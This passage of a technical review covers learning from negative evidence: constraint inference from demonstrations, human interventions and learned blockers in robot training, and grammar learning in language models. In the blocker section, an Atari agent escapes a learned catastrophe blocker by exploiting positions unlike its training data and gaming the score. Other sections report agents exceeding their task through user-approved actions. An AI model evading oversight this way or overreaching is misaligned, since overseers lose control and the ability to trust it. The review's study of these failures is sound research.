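Peng and Billard also noticed a problem they call constraint forgetting. Once the network classifies the left side of an obstacle as forbidden, the simulated robot starts going around the right side instead. The new data then contain nothing from the left, and the network may start treating the left as allowed again. They address this by storing the states most likely to be forbidden and continuing to train the network on them.

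Their later method instead marks a state as forbidden if it is beyond a chosen distance from every demonstrated state. In one simulated task, an arm had to stay within speed limits lower than its motors allowed. Peng and Billard found that after 30 demonstrations it broke the limits on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In a task with obstacles, their method found 94% of the forbidden space, but only 48% of the space it marked as forbidden was. The result depends heavily on the chosen distance. At zero, almost anywhere the demonstrator hadn't been would count as forbidden.

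### Counterfactual KKT

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) introduced the most recent of these methods, Counterfactual KKT, which uses a learned simulation to identify the demonstrator's detours. The program first learns from the demonstrations how the robot responds to its controls. It then takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, adds random changes to the controls, and compares the predicted reward with the prediction for the demonstrator's own actions. Both totals include an estimate of the reward still to come after those steps, since a burst of speed may leave a robot about to fall over.

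If a changed version scores higher than the demonstration, the program treats it as an example of forbidden behavior, without the robot having to carry it out. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is correct when the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and the predictions are exact. If the higher-scoring version had broken no constraint, the demonstrator could have earned more in total by following it and then continuing in the best permitted way, so the demonstration would not have been optimal.

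The other half of the method is named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which any optimal solution under well-behaved constraints must satisfy. Let *c* be a function that is zero or negative for permitted behavior and positive for forbidden behavior. Leaving out the terms for the robot's physics, the conditions say:

∇*r* = *λ*∇*c*, with *c* ≤ 0, *λ* ≥ 0 and *λc* = 0.

Here ∇*r* is the direction in which the reward *r* rises fastest, and *λ* measures how strongly the constraint holds the demonstrator back. If a small change would have earned more reward, *λ* must be positive and *c* must be zero, so the demonstrator was at the boundary. For example, if a robot earns more reward by walking faster but the demonstrator never exceeds a certain speed, that speed is probably the limit.

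Zhang and colleagues tested Counterfactual KKT in four simulated mazes and on five simulated robots. They compared it with ICSDICE, which also infers constraints from recorded data, and with two imitation methods, SMODICE and IQ-Learn. Counterfactual KKT learned its constraints from safe demonstrations alone, while the other three methods also received recordings of behavior that might have violated the constraints.

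In the mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas, as a share of the total area covered by either, averaged 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT, 0.43 for ICSDICE and 0.38 for SMODICE. IQ-Learn doesn't produce a map of forbidden areas. When a planner used the maps to find a route, the robot spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas with Counterfactual KKT and 14% to 21% with ICSDICE. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6% of its time there, because it cut corners.

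The table gives the robots' average number of violations in 1,000 steps. In the last column, the program had to use a learned approximation of the reward.

| Robot | What is forbidden | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Counterfactual KKT, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Moving forward too fast | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Blocked ant | Turning certain joints too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
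| Blocked hopper | Bending the foot joint too far | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Half-cheetah | Going too far backward | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker | Moving forward too fast | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the true reward, Counterfactual KKT had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five robots, but the walker still moved too fast about 7% of the time. For this test, the robots also trained on 200,000 recorded steps of imperfect behavior, after the learned constraint had filtered out those it classified as unsafe, so their final behavior didn't come from safe demonstrations alone.

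Neither half of the method works alone. With only the invented examples of forbidden behavior, the learned constraint rejected every step in the additional recordings. The half-cheetah and the walker then had no violations but earned no reward. With only the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the constraint was usually too permissive. For the ant, it accepted 99% of the recorded steps, although only 77% were allowed. The combined method accepted 68%.

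Depending on the robot, between 92% and 100% of the invented higher-scoring versions did break the rule somewhere. But as in the storeroom, the program has no information about which steps broke it. It raises the average value of *c* over the entire stretch, so it also treats permitted steps as evidence of what is forbidden. For the hopper, about a quarter of the steps in these stretches were permitted.

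### When the demonstrator had another reason

All these inferences depend on knowing what the demonstrator wanted. If the woman in the storeroom took the long way because the floor is smoother there, none of the cells has to be forbidden. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so these methods usually assume that the learner can observe the reward.

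Scobee and Sastry suggest a way around this when the learner can watch people both before and after a constraint appears. They learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used it to detect an obstacle from how people walked later. This works if people still want the same thing and the constraint was absent from the first recordings.

The last column of the table shows that violations rose on every robot when the learner only approximated the reward. On the blocked ant and the half-cheetah, they were higher than with ICSDICE. The method depends on how the reward would change if the robot did something slightly different, and a network can get this wrong even when it predicts rewards accurately for recorded behavior. Zhang and colleagues got better results by also training the network to match the true reward's rate of change, which reduced the half-cheetah's violations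 from 133.5 to 51.1. A learner that didn't know the true reward couldn't do this.

Demonstrators also make poor choices, so Chou and colleagues' definition of a demonstration allows for somewhat inefficient routes. If it allows up to 50% more steps than the best permitted route, the learner can infer from a six-step demonstration only that routes of fewer than four steps are forbidden. The storeroom has no such routes, so the detour tells the learner nothing. At 40%, the limit is about 4.3 steps and the original reasoning still works. The learner's conclusions can depend entirely on a guess about how careful the demonstrator was.

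For recordings of people in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues used probabilities instead. They treated a route as certainly unsafe if its cost was less than 90% of the human route's cost, and as 50% likely to be unsafe at 95%. As they had expected, the learned map was less accurate than in any of their other experiments. Scobee and Sastry's method tolerates inefficient routes but not broken rules. If the demonstrator crosses a forbidden cell even once, the program can no longer learn that the cell is forbidden, just as one mistaken example makes Valiant's program permanently delete a condition.

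Even a perfect demonstrator with a known goal gives no evidence that a place is forbidden if going there would never have helped. The half-cheetah earns reward for speed in either direction, so a demonstrator who never goes too far backward gives up reward, which suggests that the area is forbidden. If only forward speed earned reward, the demonstrator would lose no reward by staying out of that area, and the demonstrations would be no evidence that it was forbidden.

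This matters most when circumstances change, and one reason to learn constraints is to reuse them in new tasks. In the storeroom, D never offered a shortcut, so the woman's demonstrations don't show whether the robot may use it. If someone now leaves a box in the top-left corner, the robot can reach the goal only through D.

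## Human interventions as sparse negative evidence, from 2011

If the robot in the storeroom heads for D and the woman grabs the controls, it learns that heading for D was unacceptable, which none of her demonstrations could show. In an *intervention*, a person stops, overrides or takes over from an agent while it acts. The learner can infer that the agent's last actions were unacceptable, that whatever the person did instead is acceptable, and that the actions before that were at least tolerable, since the person would otherwise have stepped in sooner. Only the first of these is negative evidence, and it usually covers very few steps.

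### Labeling the states the learner reaches

Pomerleau's driver kept to the middle of the road, so Pomerleau had to create images of the van drifting off course. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let the learner drift and asked an expert what it should have done. Their algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), presented at a conference in 2011, begins with behavioral cloning. It then repeats a cycle many times in which the learner acts on its own, the expert gives the action she would have taken in each state the learner reached, and the program retrains on all the labels so far.

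A cloned learner that errs with probability *ε* per step in the expert's own states can make up to *T*²*ε* mistakes in *T* steps, because one mistake may lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that is up to one mistake per run, compared with one per 100 runs if mistakes did not compound. DAgger's extra loss grows with *uTε*, where *ε* is now the error rate in states the learner itself reaches and *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert acts from then on. *u* is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as *T* if mistakes are irreversible, in which case DAgger loses its advantage over cloning.

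Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. Extra laps by the expert didn't help a learner trained by behavioral cloning, since the laps were all much alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 labels each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

The expert's labels are still positive examples. If the learner steers 8 degrees left and the expert labels that state 10, she hasn't said that 8 is wrong. Because she labels every state, her labels don't distinguish a harmless difference from one that causes a crash.

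### Taking the wheel

Drivers also struggle to give good steering labels when they aren't controlling the car, because they can't feel the effect of their steering. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) instead had the driver watch, take the wheel when the car entered a state she considered unsafe, and hand it back afterwards. The program trained only on her recoveries. In simulated tests on a road with parked cars, its car left the road and hit other cars less often than those driven by programs trained with DAgger or cloning.

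A learner trained only on recoveries may recover very well but still keep heading for the wall. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) therefore use the whole recording, an idea from their earlier paper *Learning from Interventions*. Their robot assigns a cost *Q*(*s*, *a*) to each action *a* in each state *s* and picks the action with the lowest cost. A threshold *B* separates acceptable from unacceptable costs.

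| Part of the recording | Constraint | Loss when the robot violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in control, until shortly before the takeover | *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B* | max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *B*) |
| Robot's last steps before the takeover | *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B* | max(0, *B* − *Q*(*s*, *a*)) |
| Human in control | *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *Q*(*s*, *a*′) for every other action *a*′ | Sum over *a*′ of max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*′)) |

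Training minimizes the total, with a weight *λ* on the last row. If *B* is 0 and the robot assigns a cost of 0.3 to an action that nobody interrupted, the loss is 0.3 and training lowers the cost. A stop button provides enough data for the first two rows, because they don't depend on what the human does after taking over.

Spencer and colleagues tested this on a small robot car at a sharp right turn. Behavioral cloning still hadn't learned to avoid collisions after 24 demonstrations. Their method needed 1,120 recorded steps, 311 of them under human control. HG-DAgger needed 560 steps, 223 of them under human control, but its car weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217 against 0.0135 for their method and 0.0114 for a human driver. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, whereas their method had also learned from the smooth stretches where nobody intervened.

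### Late interventions

People take over after something has gone wrong, so the learner has to work out which earlier action to blame. Spencer and colleagues blamed the last 15 steps, or about 3 meters, because the robot planned 15 steps ahead. If the car had turned towards the wall 20 steps before the takeover, the turn would have been labeled good enough and only the approach would have been labeled bad. A longer window would include the turn but might also include harmless steps. The human's first actions can also be a problem, and *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version of the rule in which the bad states continue until shortly before the driver hands back control.

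People may intervene even when no single action is to blame. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, recording about 200,000 steps. Judged against a well-trained reference program, the robot's actions were about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. The difference was that the robot had stopped making progress when people intervened. People's corrections were also worse than the reference program's actions and worse than ordinary demonstrations. A learner that treated each intervention as a prohibition would rule out actions that were merely failing to make progress.

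Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties, can assign blame without a fixed window. *RLIF* (2023) penalizes the robot when a person takes over. The algorithm passes part of the penalty back to earlier steps, so a turn that usually leads to a takeover gradually gets the blame.

Q-OIL instead gives a bonus for the human's corrective actions. If that bonus flowed backward in the same way, and each step back kept 99% of the value, an action ten steps before the correction would get about 90% of the bonus, and the robot could learn to get stuck so that someone would rescue it. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore keep two estimates of value and leave the bonus out of the one they pass back. They report success rates 10% to 50% higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

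The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes how the robot can also ask for help before anyone steps in, for example when its situation is unfamiliar or failure looks likely. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) finds that the timing of such handovers affects how useful the expert's corrections are.

### A classifier that learned to block

An agent can't learn by making a mistake that must never happen. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person block catastrophic actions in three Atari games before they took effect. The catastrophes were entering the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting the agent's own barriers in *Space Invaders* and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. The researchers chose catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment, which largely avoided the problem of working out which step was to blame.

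One person watched every frame for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. When he blocked an action, the agent received a penalty and the game received a safe action instead. A neural network then learned to imitate his decisions and took over the blocking permanently. Its threshold for blocking was set low because missing a catastrophe was worse than stopping a safe action.

In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes. The *Pong* blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Penalties without blocking weren't enough, because the *Pong* agent kept forgetting what it had learned about the zone and entering it again.

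The amount of human labor needed depends mainly on how rare the negative examples are. In *Pong*, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and the blocker needed 120 catastrophes to learn from. At first, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, so the work took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, the rate fell to about one in 100,000. If the rate had been that low from the start, teaching the same simple rule would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.

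In *Road Runner*, an early blocker seemed to work for the agent's first 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, which let it replay part of the first level for more points. The blocker presumably failed because that position looked unlike its training examples. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's 20,000 training labels and retrained it, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

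Newer systems also use learned programs for oversight. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains one to decide when to take over from a robot and what to do, with a human as backup. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard for agents built on language models, penalizing it more for missing an unsafe action than for stopping a safe one. Together with safety instructions that the system updated after every task, the guard reduced unsafe outcomes to 14%, compared with 24% for the best alternative. But it learned from safety benchmark feedback, which labels outcomes far more reliably than a busy user does.

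### What silence is worth

Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are bad, and its supervisor interrupts 60% of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Out of 1,000 actions, she interrupts 60 and lets 940 pass, including 40 bad ones. An uninterrupted action therefore still has a 4.3% chance of being bad.

If the agent takes the same action three times and she has an independent 60% chance of catching a bad action each time, she will miss a bad action all three times with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. If she doesn't interrupt any of the three, the chance that the action is bad is 0.0064/(0.9 + 0.0064), or 0.7%.

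This works only if her misses are independent and the learner knows how often she misses. The table shows the chance that an action is bad after different numbers of uninterrupted repetitions.

| Supervisor | 1 repetition | 3 repetitions | 10 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of bad actions, independently each time | 4.3% | 0.7% | 0.001% |
| Tired: catches 10%, independently each time | 9.1% | 7.5% | 3.7% |
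| Watches 60% of sessions and catches everything in them; all repetitions fall in one session | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Never watches | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If a learner assumes the top row but the supervisor is tired, then after ten repetitions it will put the chance that the action is bad at about 1 in 86,000, when the true figure is 1 in 27. Misses also repeat when the supervisor doesn't understand a command, since one that puzzled her once will probably puzzle her again.

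Her interruptions can mislead as well. If she also stops 5% of the good actions because the agent seems slow, 45 of her 105 interruptions are of good actions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking permission, which spared them hundreds of requests per session. Since nobody was reviewing the actions, the lack of objections was not evidence of what was allowed. In 31 cases, users saw a request that didn't show what the command would do.

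Even an explicit "yes" can be weak evidence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote their own rules for when an agent had to check with them. Under these rules, agents still took 148 actions that went beyond the task, and users had approved 133 of them. A learner that counted approvals as positive examples would have added all 133 to the permitted set.

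One remedy is to measure what share of bad actions the supervisor catches. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes doing this by showing reviewers deliberately wrong proposals and blocking the actions before they do harm. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the best estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Across that interval, the chance that an action is bad after three uninterrupted repetitions would range from less than 0.1% to 2.8%. In *MILE* (2025), the robot instead learns a model of when its supervisor intervenes and why she sometimes doesn't.

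### Approvals, denials and edits

Coding agents already ask users to approve many of their actions, so they can collect positive and negative examples without extra work. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that uses these approvals and denials to learn when to ask. After each decision, it updates a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns 13 features of a proposed action into a score. The features include the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions.

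In the demonstration, when the score is above 0.9, Hedwig acts silently, and when it is below 0.2, Hedwig stops to ask. In between, it acts but lists the action for later review. It also stores the developer's corrections as short notes and adds relevant ones to later prompts. Firm prohibitions, such as a ban on writing to a certain folder, bypass the learned score.

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on two small tasks with 11 file changes. Hedwig had learned from 20 invented decisions by a cautious developer, while Claude Code was given her preferences as written rules. A language model judged that four changes needed her approval. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code asked about only two. With a permissive developer, for whom no change needed approval, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did. This was a single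 run with no real users, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how well Hedwig would learn from actual developers.

The learned weights also look odd. The cautious developer denied risky changes, yet by the paper's own definition, her decisions made the "risky change" feature count more in favor of automatic approval. The permissive developer's decisions did the opposite. Other features, such as the number of earlier denials, may have captured the expected effect, or the sign may be reversed in the paper.

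In an example from Shukla and colleagues, five approvals make Hedwig less likely to ask about a particular file. In the earlier calculation, five approvals by someone who catches 60% of bad actions leave a 0.1% chance that the action is bad. If she catches only 10%, the chance is still 6.2%. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and advise against treating it as a stable preference.

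They also recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If a user stops an agent from deleting a folder, she may mean that it chose the wrong folder, that she needs a backup first, or that it must never delete anything. Her denial rules out the hypothesis that the agent may delete any folder, but the agent still has to guess how far the prohibition extends.

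An edit gives the agent an acceptable replacement, but like a parent's recast, it doesn't establish that the original was wrong. A developer who rewrites a working function may have found a mistake, or she may just prefer her own style.

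## Whether language models learn grammatical prohibitions from text, from 2019

A language model learns mainly from positive examples. Nearly all of its training text consists of sentences that somebody found acceptable, and apart from the occasional page of grammar advice, nothing in it marks *Mom laughed the baby* as wrong. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, learned from about 8 billion words of web pages by predicting each word from the words before it. Researchers test proposed solutions to Baker's paradox by training models of the same design on edited text, an experiment they can't run on a child.

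For each word in the text, the training program calculates a *loss* of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word, and adjusts the network to reduce this loss. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so giving probability to words that never occur raises the loss. Suppose a model gives "me" a 2% chance after "laughed". Whenever another word follows, that 2% adds about 0.03 bits to the loss. Wang and colleagues' transcripts contain 1,781 uses of the verb, over which this adds up to about 52 bits.

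Training therefore lowers the probability of forms that don't occur, whether they are forbidden or just rare. Every use of "laugh" without an object, including *made me laugh*, helps lower the probability of "laugh" with an object, so the effect resembles entrenchment. But the network uses the same adjustable numbers, or parameters, for all verbs. Training on *boil the water* can change its predictions for other verbs that occur in similar sentences, which can make a form that never occurs more probable.

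Chatbots get further training in which people or programs rate their answers, and a low rating is a kind of negative example. A clean test of what a model can learn from text alone therefore needs a *base model*, which has had only the first stage of training. Guo and colleagues chose base models because later training can shift a model's probabilities in ways that are hard to interpret.

### Improbable and ungrammatical

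A language model gives every string of words some probability, so unlike Gold's learner, it never excludes a sentence outright. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, don't regard this as a fault, because a useful model has to cope with people's mistakes. But a sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because people seldom have reason to say it. GPT-2 gives the grammatical *The moons emerge* a lower probability than the ungrammatical *The moon emerge*, presumably because people rarely write about more than one moon.

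In Hu and colleagues' account, a speaker starts with a message *m*, which has probability P(*m*). She makes an error in expressing it with a small probability *ε*, and there are *K* errors she could make. If *s* is the correct sentence and *s*′ contains one error, then approximately:

P(*s*) = P(*m*)(1 − *ε*) and P(*s*′) = P(*m*) × *ε*(1 − *ε*)/*K*, so P(*s*)/P(*s*′) = *K*/*ε*.

When a correct sentence and a version with an error express the same message, the probability of the message cancels out of the comparison. If speakers make an error in one sentence in 100, and ten errors are equally likely, the correct sentence is about 1,000 times as probable as the version with a particular error. But a correct sentence whose message is 10,000 times rarer would be less probable than the sentence with the error.

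Researchers therefore use *minimal pairs*, nearly identical sentences that differ in one point of grammar. BLiMP, published by Alex Warstadt and colleagues in 2020, contains about 67,000 such pairs. In one pair, Tina's supervisor "insulted" Jeffrey's sons in one sentence and "smiled" them in the other. A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the sentence with "insulted".

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B on several collections of English sentence pairs. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers mixed all the sentences together, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even with corrections for length and word frequency. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. The difference between the two results is modest but in the direction their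 account predicts.

Evelina Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence without seeing a better version next to it. If probability reflected grammaticality, they argue, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. On Hu and colleagues' account, we should not expect such a cut-off, because messages differ so much in probability.

Another way to answer the objection is to look inside the network, which represents each sentence as a long list of numbers. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, averaged these lists separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then classified new sentences by where each fell along the line between the two averages. Using examples from the linguistics literature, they tested 25 models on BLiMP's 67 sets of sentences. The method worked on 13% of the sets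 for the smallest model and 94% for the largest.

Li and Kim also calculated the averages from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A method that was detecting probability should then have failed, but accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points in any model. The networks therefore contain information about grammaticality that is largely separate from probability. Text alone may be enough for a network to separate the two kinds of sentence, but Li and Kim needed sentences that people had already labeled as ungrammatical to find this information and to identify which kind was wrong.

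### Exceptions to the passive

Many of BLiMP's pairs test general rules, such as agreement between subject and verb, whereas Baker's paradox is about exceptions. Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, examined sentences such as *Five days was lasted by the vacation*. For 28 verbs, they measured how much lower people rated the passive than the active, which they call the *passive drop*. They calculated the same difference from language models' probabilities for the sentences.

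More training text did not bring the models closer to people's judgments. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.71 for models trained on 100 million words, roughly what an English speaker has heard by age 13. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 for four versions of GPT-2, trained on about 80 times as much text.

In the 100 million words, the verb "last" occurred 5,666 times in the active and four times in the passive. At least one of the four was a mistake, "It was fun while it was lasted." Valiant's program would treat a single example like this as proof that the passive is allowed, but a model that learns probabilities can give it very little weight. Across verbs, the ratio of active to passive uses correlated at only 0.21 with the models' passive drop, so the models' judgments did not simply follow this ratio.

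In the later study, which scored sentences differently, Leong and Linzen found a correlation of 0.91 between the average passive drops of models and people. A program that only counted sequences of up to three words reached 0.68. On a separate set of ratings covering 475 verbs, the language models' correlation was only 0.42, partly because those ratings were less consistent.

To find out what the models had learned from, Leong and Linzen changed the training text and trained new models. The verb "drop" originally had 3,279 active uses with an object and 1,146 passive uses. They kept 3,253 of the active uses and 18 of the passive ones, which gave "drop" the same ratio as "last". They did this with 12 pairs of verbs. The altered verb's passive drop increased in every pair, but in 11 of the 12 it was still smaller than that of the verb whose ratio it now shared.

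This supports a role for frequency, but deleting passive sentences also removes positive examples. A more direct test used a made-up verb that appeared in up to 2,000 active sentences and never in the passive. Its passive drop grew with the number of active sentences, as entrenchment predicts. However, the scores of test sentences containing the verb also rose, apparently in the passive as well as the active. The drop could therefore have grown because active sentences gained probability faster than passive ones, without the passive ones becoming less probable.

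Leong and Linzen also tested Pinker's idea that a verb resists the passive if its object isn't affected by what happens. They replaced "dropped" with "lasted" in some active sentences in the training text, so that in one a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. Similar changes consistently reduced the passive drop for "cost" and "resemble", but not for "last", possibly because most uses of "last" have no object, as in *I expect it to last*, and the researchers didn't change those.

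The made-up verb gave the opposite result. Its passive drop was slightly larger when it had replaced verbs such as "murdered" and "robbed" than when it had replaced verbs such as "bordered" and "heard". The paper counts this as support for the role of meaning, but Pinker's idea predicts that verbs like "murdered" should take the passive more easily. The difference was only just statistically significant, so it isn't strong evidence either way.

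### Two tests of preemption

An active sentence is evidence against the missing passive under entrenchment because it uses the same verb, and it may also be evidence under preemption because it has the same meaning. Leong and Linzen's experiments therefore can't separate the two explanations. Two studies published in May and September 2026 tried to separate them and reached different conclusions.

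In the May study, Guo and colleagues tested 14 models on 120 combinations of a verb and a pattern (80 dative, 20 causative and 20 locative). They measured how much less predictable the unusual form was than the usual one, in bits per word. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the difference was 3.12 for "donate" and 0.21 for "give". Across the 80 dative verbs, its differences correlated at 0.79 with people's preferences from an earlier experiment with 50,000 choices between sentences. The correlation was 0.41 for a program that counted sequences of up to five words.

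They then compared 20 verbs that have one dominant alternative, such as "donate" (people nearly always say *donate the books to the library*), with 20 that don't, such as "swim". The groups were equally frequent overall, so entrenchment predicts similar results for both. For LLaMA-2 7B, the average difference was 2.36 bits per word for verbs with a dominant alternative and 0.91 for those without one.

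Preemption predicts this, but how Guo and colleagues chose the verbs could produce much of the same effect. They put a verb in the first group if one form accounted for at least 60% of its relevant uses. A model will give that form a high probability, which increases the difference even if the bad sentence is equally improbable in both groups.

Finally, Guo and colleagues briefly trained GPT-2 further on sentences with ten dative verbs. Tripling the frequency of the usual form, as in *donated the books to the library*, increased the difference by 0.73 bits per word, while tripling that of the unusual form reduced it by only 0.29. They argue that preemption predicts this asymmetry, because an established form should block the alternative. They also acknowledge another explanation. GPT-2's earlier training text contained the usual forms much more often, so the extra sentences may have reinforced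 an existing preference in one case and had to overcome it in the other.

In the September study, Wang and colleagues controlled what their models learned from the start, training models with 115 million parameters on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. That is about as much as a child hears in 4 to 13 years. They tested six verbs that don't normally take an object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". Models trained on the full text gave sentences like *Tommy made Mary laugh* a higher probability than *Tommy laughed Mary*, and the same was true of the other five verbs. For verbs such as "hit", the version without "made" was more probable, so the models didn't just favor "made" everywhere.

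For each verb, Wang and colleagues made two versions of the text and trained five models on each, starting each model from a different random state. For "laugh", the first version left out all 99 sentences like *She made him laugh*, and the second left out 99 other uses, such as *He laughed*. "Laugh" appeared equally often in both, so entrenchment predicts no difference between the models. Preemption predicts that models trained on the first version will give *Tommy laughed Mary* a higher probability, because that version lacks the alternative with the same meaning.

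The error was generally less probable in the first version, the opposite of what preemption predicts. Training on sentences like *She made him laugh* seems to have made the models assign a higher probability to *She laughed him*. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned from verbs like "boil", which people use in both patterns, that the patterns go together, and so treated a verb's appearance in one as evidence for the other. Baker's paradox arises from this same generalization.

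The result was less stable for the rarest verbs. Wang and colleagues had reduced all verbs to their basic forms, so that "laughed" and "laughing" both became "laugh". When they repeated the experiment without this step, the effect reversed for "sneeze" and "smile", which appeared only 31 and 15 times with verbs like "made".

They also tracked the probabilities during training. After a batch of text containing a sentence like *She made him laugh*, the probabilities of the good sentence and the error usually moved in the same direction. This fits their explanation, but each batch contained about 8,000 words, and the two test sentences share a verb and two names. Anything else in the batch that affected those words could have moved both probabilities.

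The result changed when the researchers removed sentences of this kind for every verb, 7,452 in all. These models assigned the errors somewhat higher probability than models that had lost the same number of other uses, as preemption predicts. The effect was weak, but for most verbs it was nearly as large when the researchers kept sentences like *made the water boil* and removed only those with verbs that don't take an object. The exception was "laugh", for which the effect was reversed. For a verb like "cry", hearing *made him smile* and *made him sleep* may be evidence against *cried her*, even though hearing *made her cry* is not.

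### Measuring the error alone or against the correct form

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Guo and colleagues subtract the loss on the good sentence from the loss on the bad one, while Wang and colleagues use only the loss on the bad sentence. Wang and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' extra training used the same kind of good sentence whose loss is subtracted. Training on *donated the books to the library* lowers the loss on that form, so the difference can grow even if the model has learned nothing about *donated the library the books*.

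The following invented figures show how the two measures can point in opposite directions. A higher loss means that a sentence is less probable.

| What the text lacks | Loss on *Tommy laughed Mary* | Loss on *Tommy made Mary laugh* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 other uses of "laugh" | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 99 uses like *She made him laugh* | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The difference between the error and the good sentence is larger when the model has seen *She made him laugh*, which looks like preemption. But the error is also slightly more probable then (it scores 5.0 instead of 5.1, and lower means more probable), which looks like the opposite of preemption. When Wang and colleagues applied Guo and colleagues' measure to their own models, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" did seem to show preemption, and the change in the difference came from the probability of the good sentence.

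The objection is sound, but using only the loss on the error also has a problem. Removing every sentence like *She made him laugh* also removes many mentions of one person making another laugh. In Hu and colleagues' terms, this lowers P(*m*), the probability of the message, so the error could become less probable even if what the model has learned about grammar hasn't changed. Subtracting the loss on the good sentence is meant to cancel P(*m*), but here the difference also includes the deletion's direct effect on the good sentence.

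This problem could explain Wang and colleagues' results for single verbs. It can't easily explain the result for all verbs together, because the errors became more probable even though the same mentions were missing. The result for all verbs is therefore more convincing evidence about preemption, although the effect was weaker. A test that depends little on probability, like Li and Kim's, might show whether the single-verb results reflect a change in grammar.

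Experiments with children, such as Brooks and Tomasello's, face a similar difficulty. The difference between two forms is a reasonable guide to which one a speaker will choose, but it doesn't show whether she would reject the other.

### From text to children

Both 2026 studies support the claim that a learner can learn to prefer *made Mary laugh* over *laughed Mary* without being told the second is wrong. Wang and colleagues' models did so from no more words than a child hears, and without built-in verb classes like Pinker's. This counts against the argument that learning such a preference from positive examples requires innate knowledge of language, but it doesn't show that children learn it the same way.

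Preemption depends on knowing what a speaker meant and what else she could have said. People learning Freddie the frog's language could see what was happening, and they treated a missing form as evidence only when it would have described the same event. Wang and colleagues gave their models only text. They also counted every sentence like *She made him laugh* as competing with the error, though the two don't always compete. Someone who says that a joke made John laugh may have had no reason to consider *The joke laughed John*, since *John laughed* would often have done just as well.

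The models' failure to show preemption for single verbs is therefore weak evidence against preemption in children. The failure may mean that a learner needs to see the situation as well as hear the words. Researchers could test this by adding descriptions of the scene to the training text. Leong and Linzen point out that children also differ from the models in that they want to be understood and adults sometimes reformulate what they say.

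Researchers could test for the effect across verbs in people by teaching them several made-up verbs in sentences like *She made him cham*, then asking whether they reject the shorter form for another verb they have never heard with "made". Boyd and Goldberg's adult participants similarly extended what they had learned to new adjectives. Most studies of preemption in verbs would miss such an effect because they count only sentences containing the verb in question.

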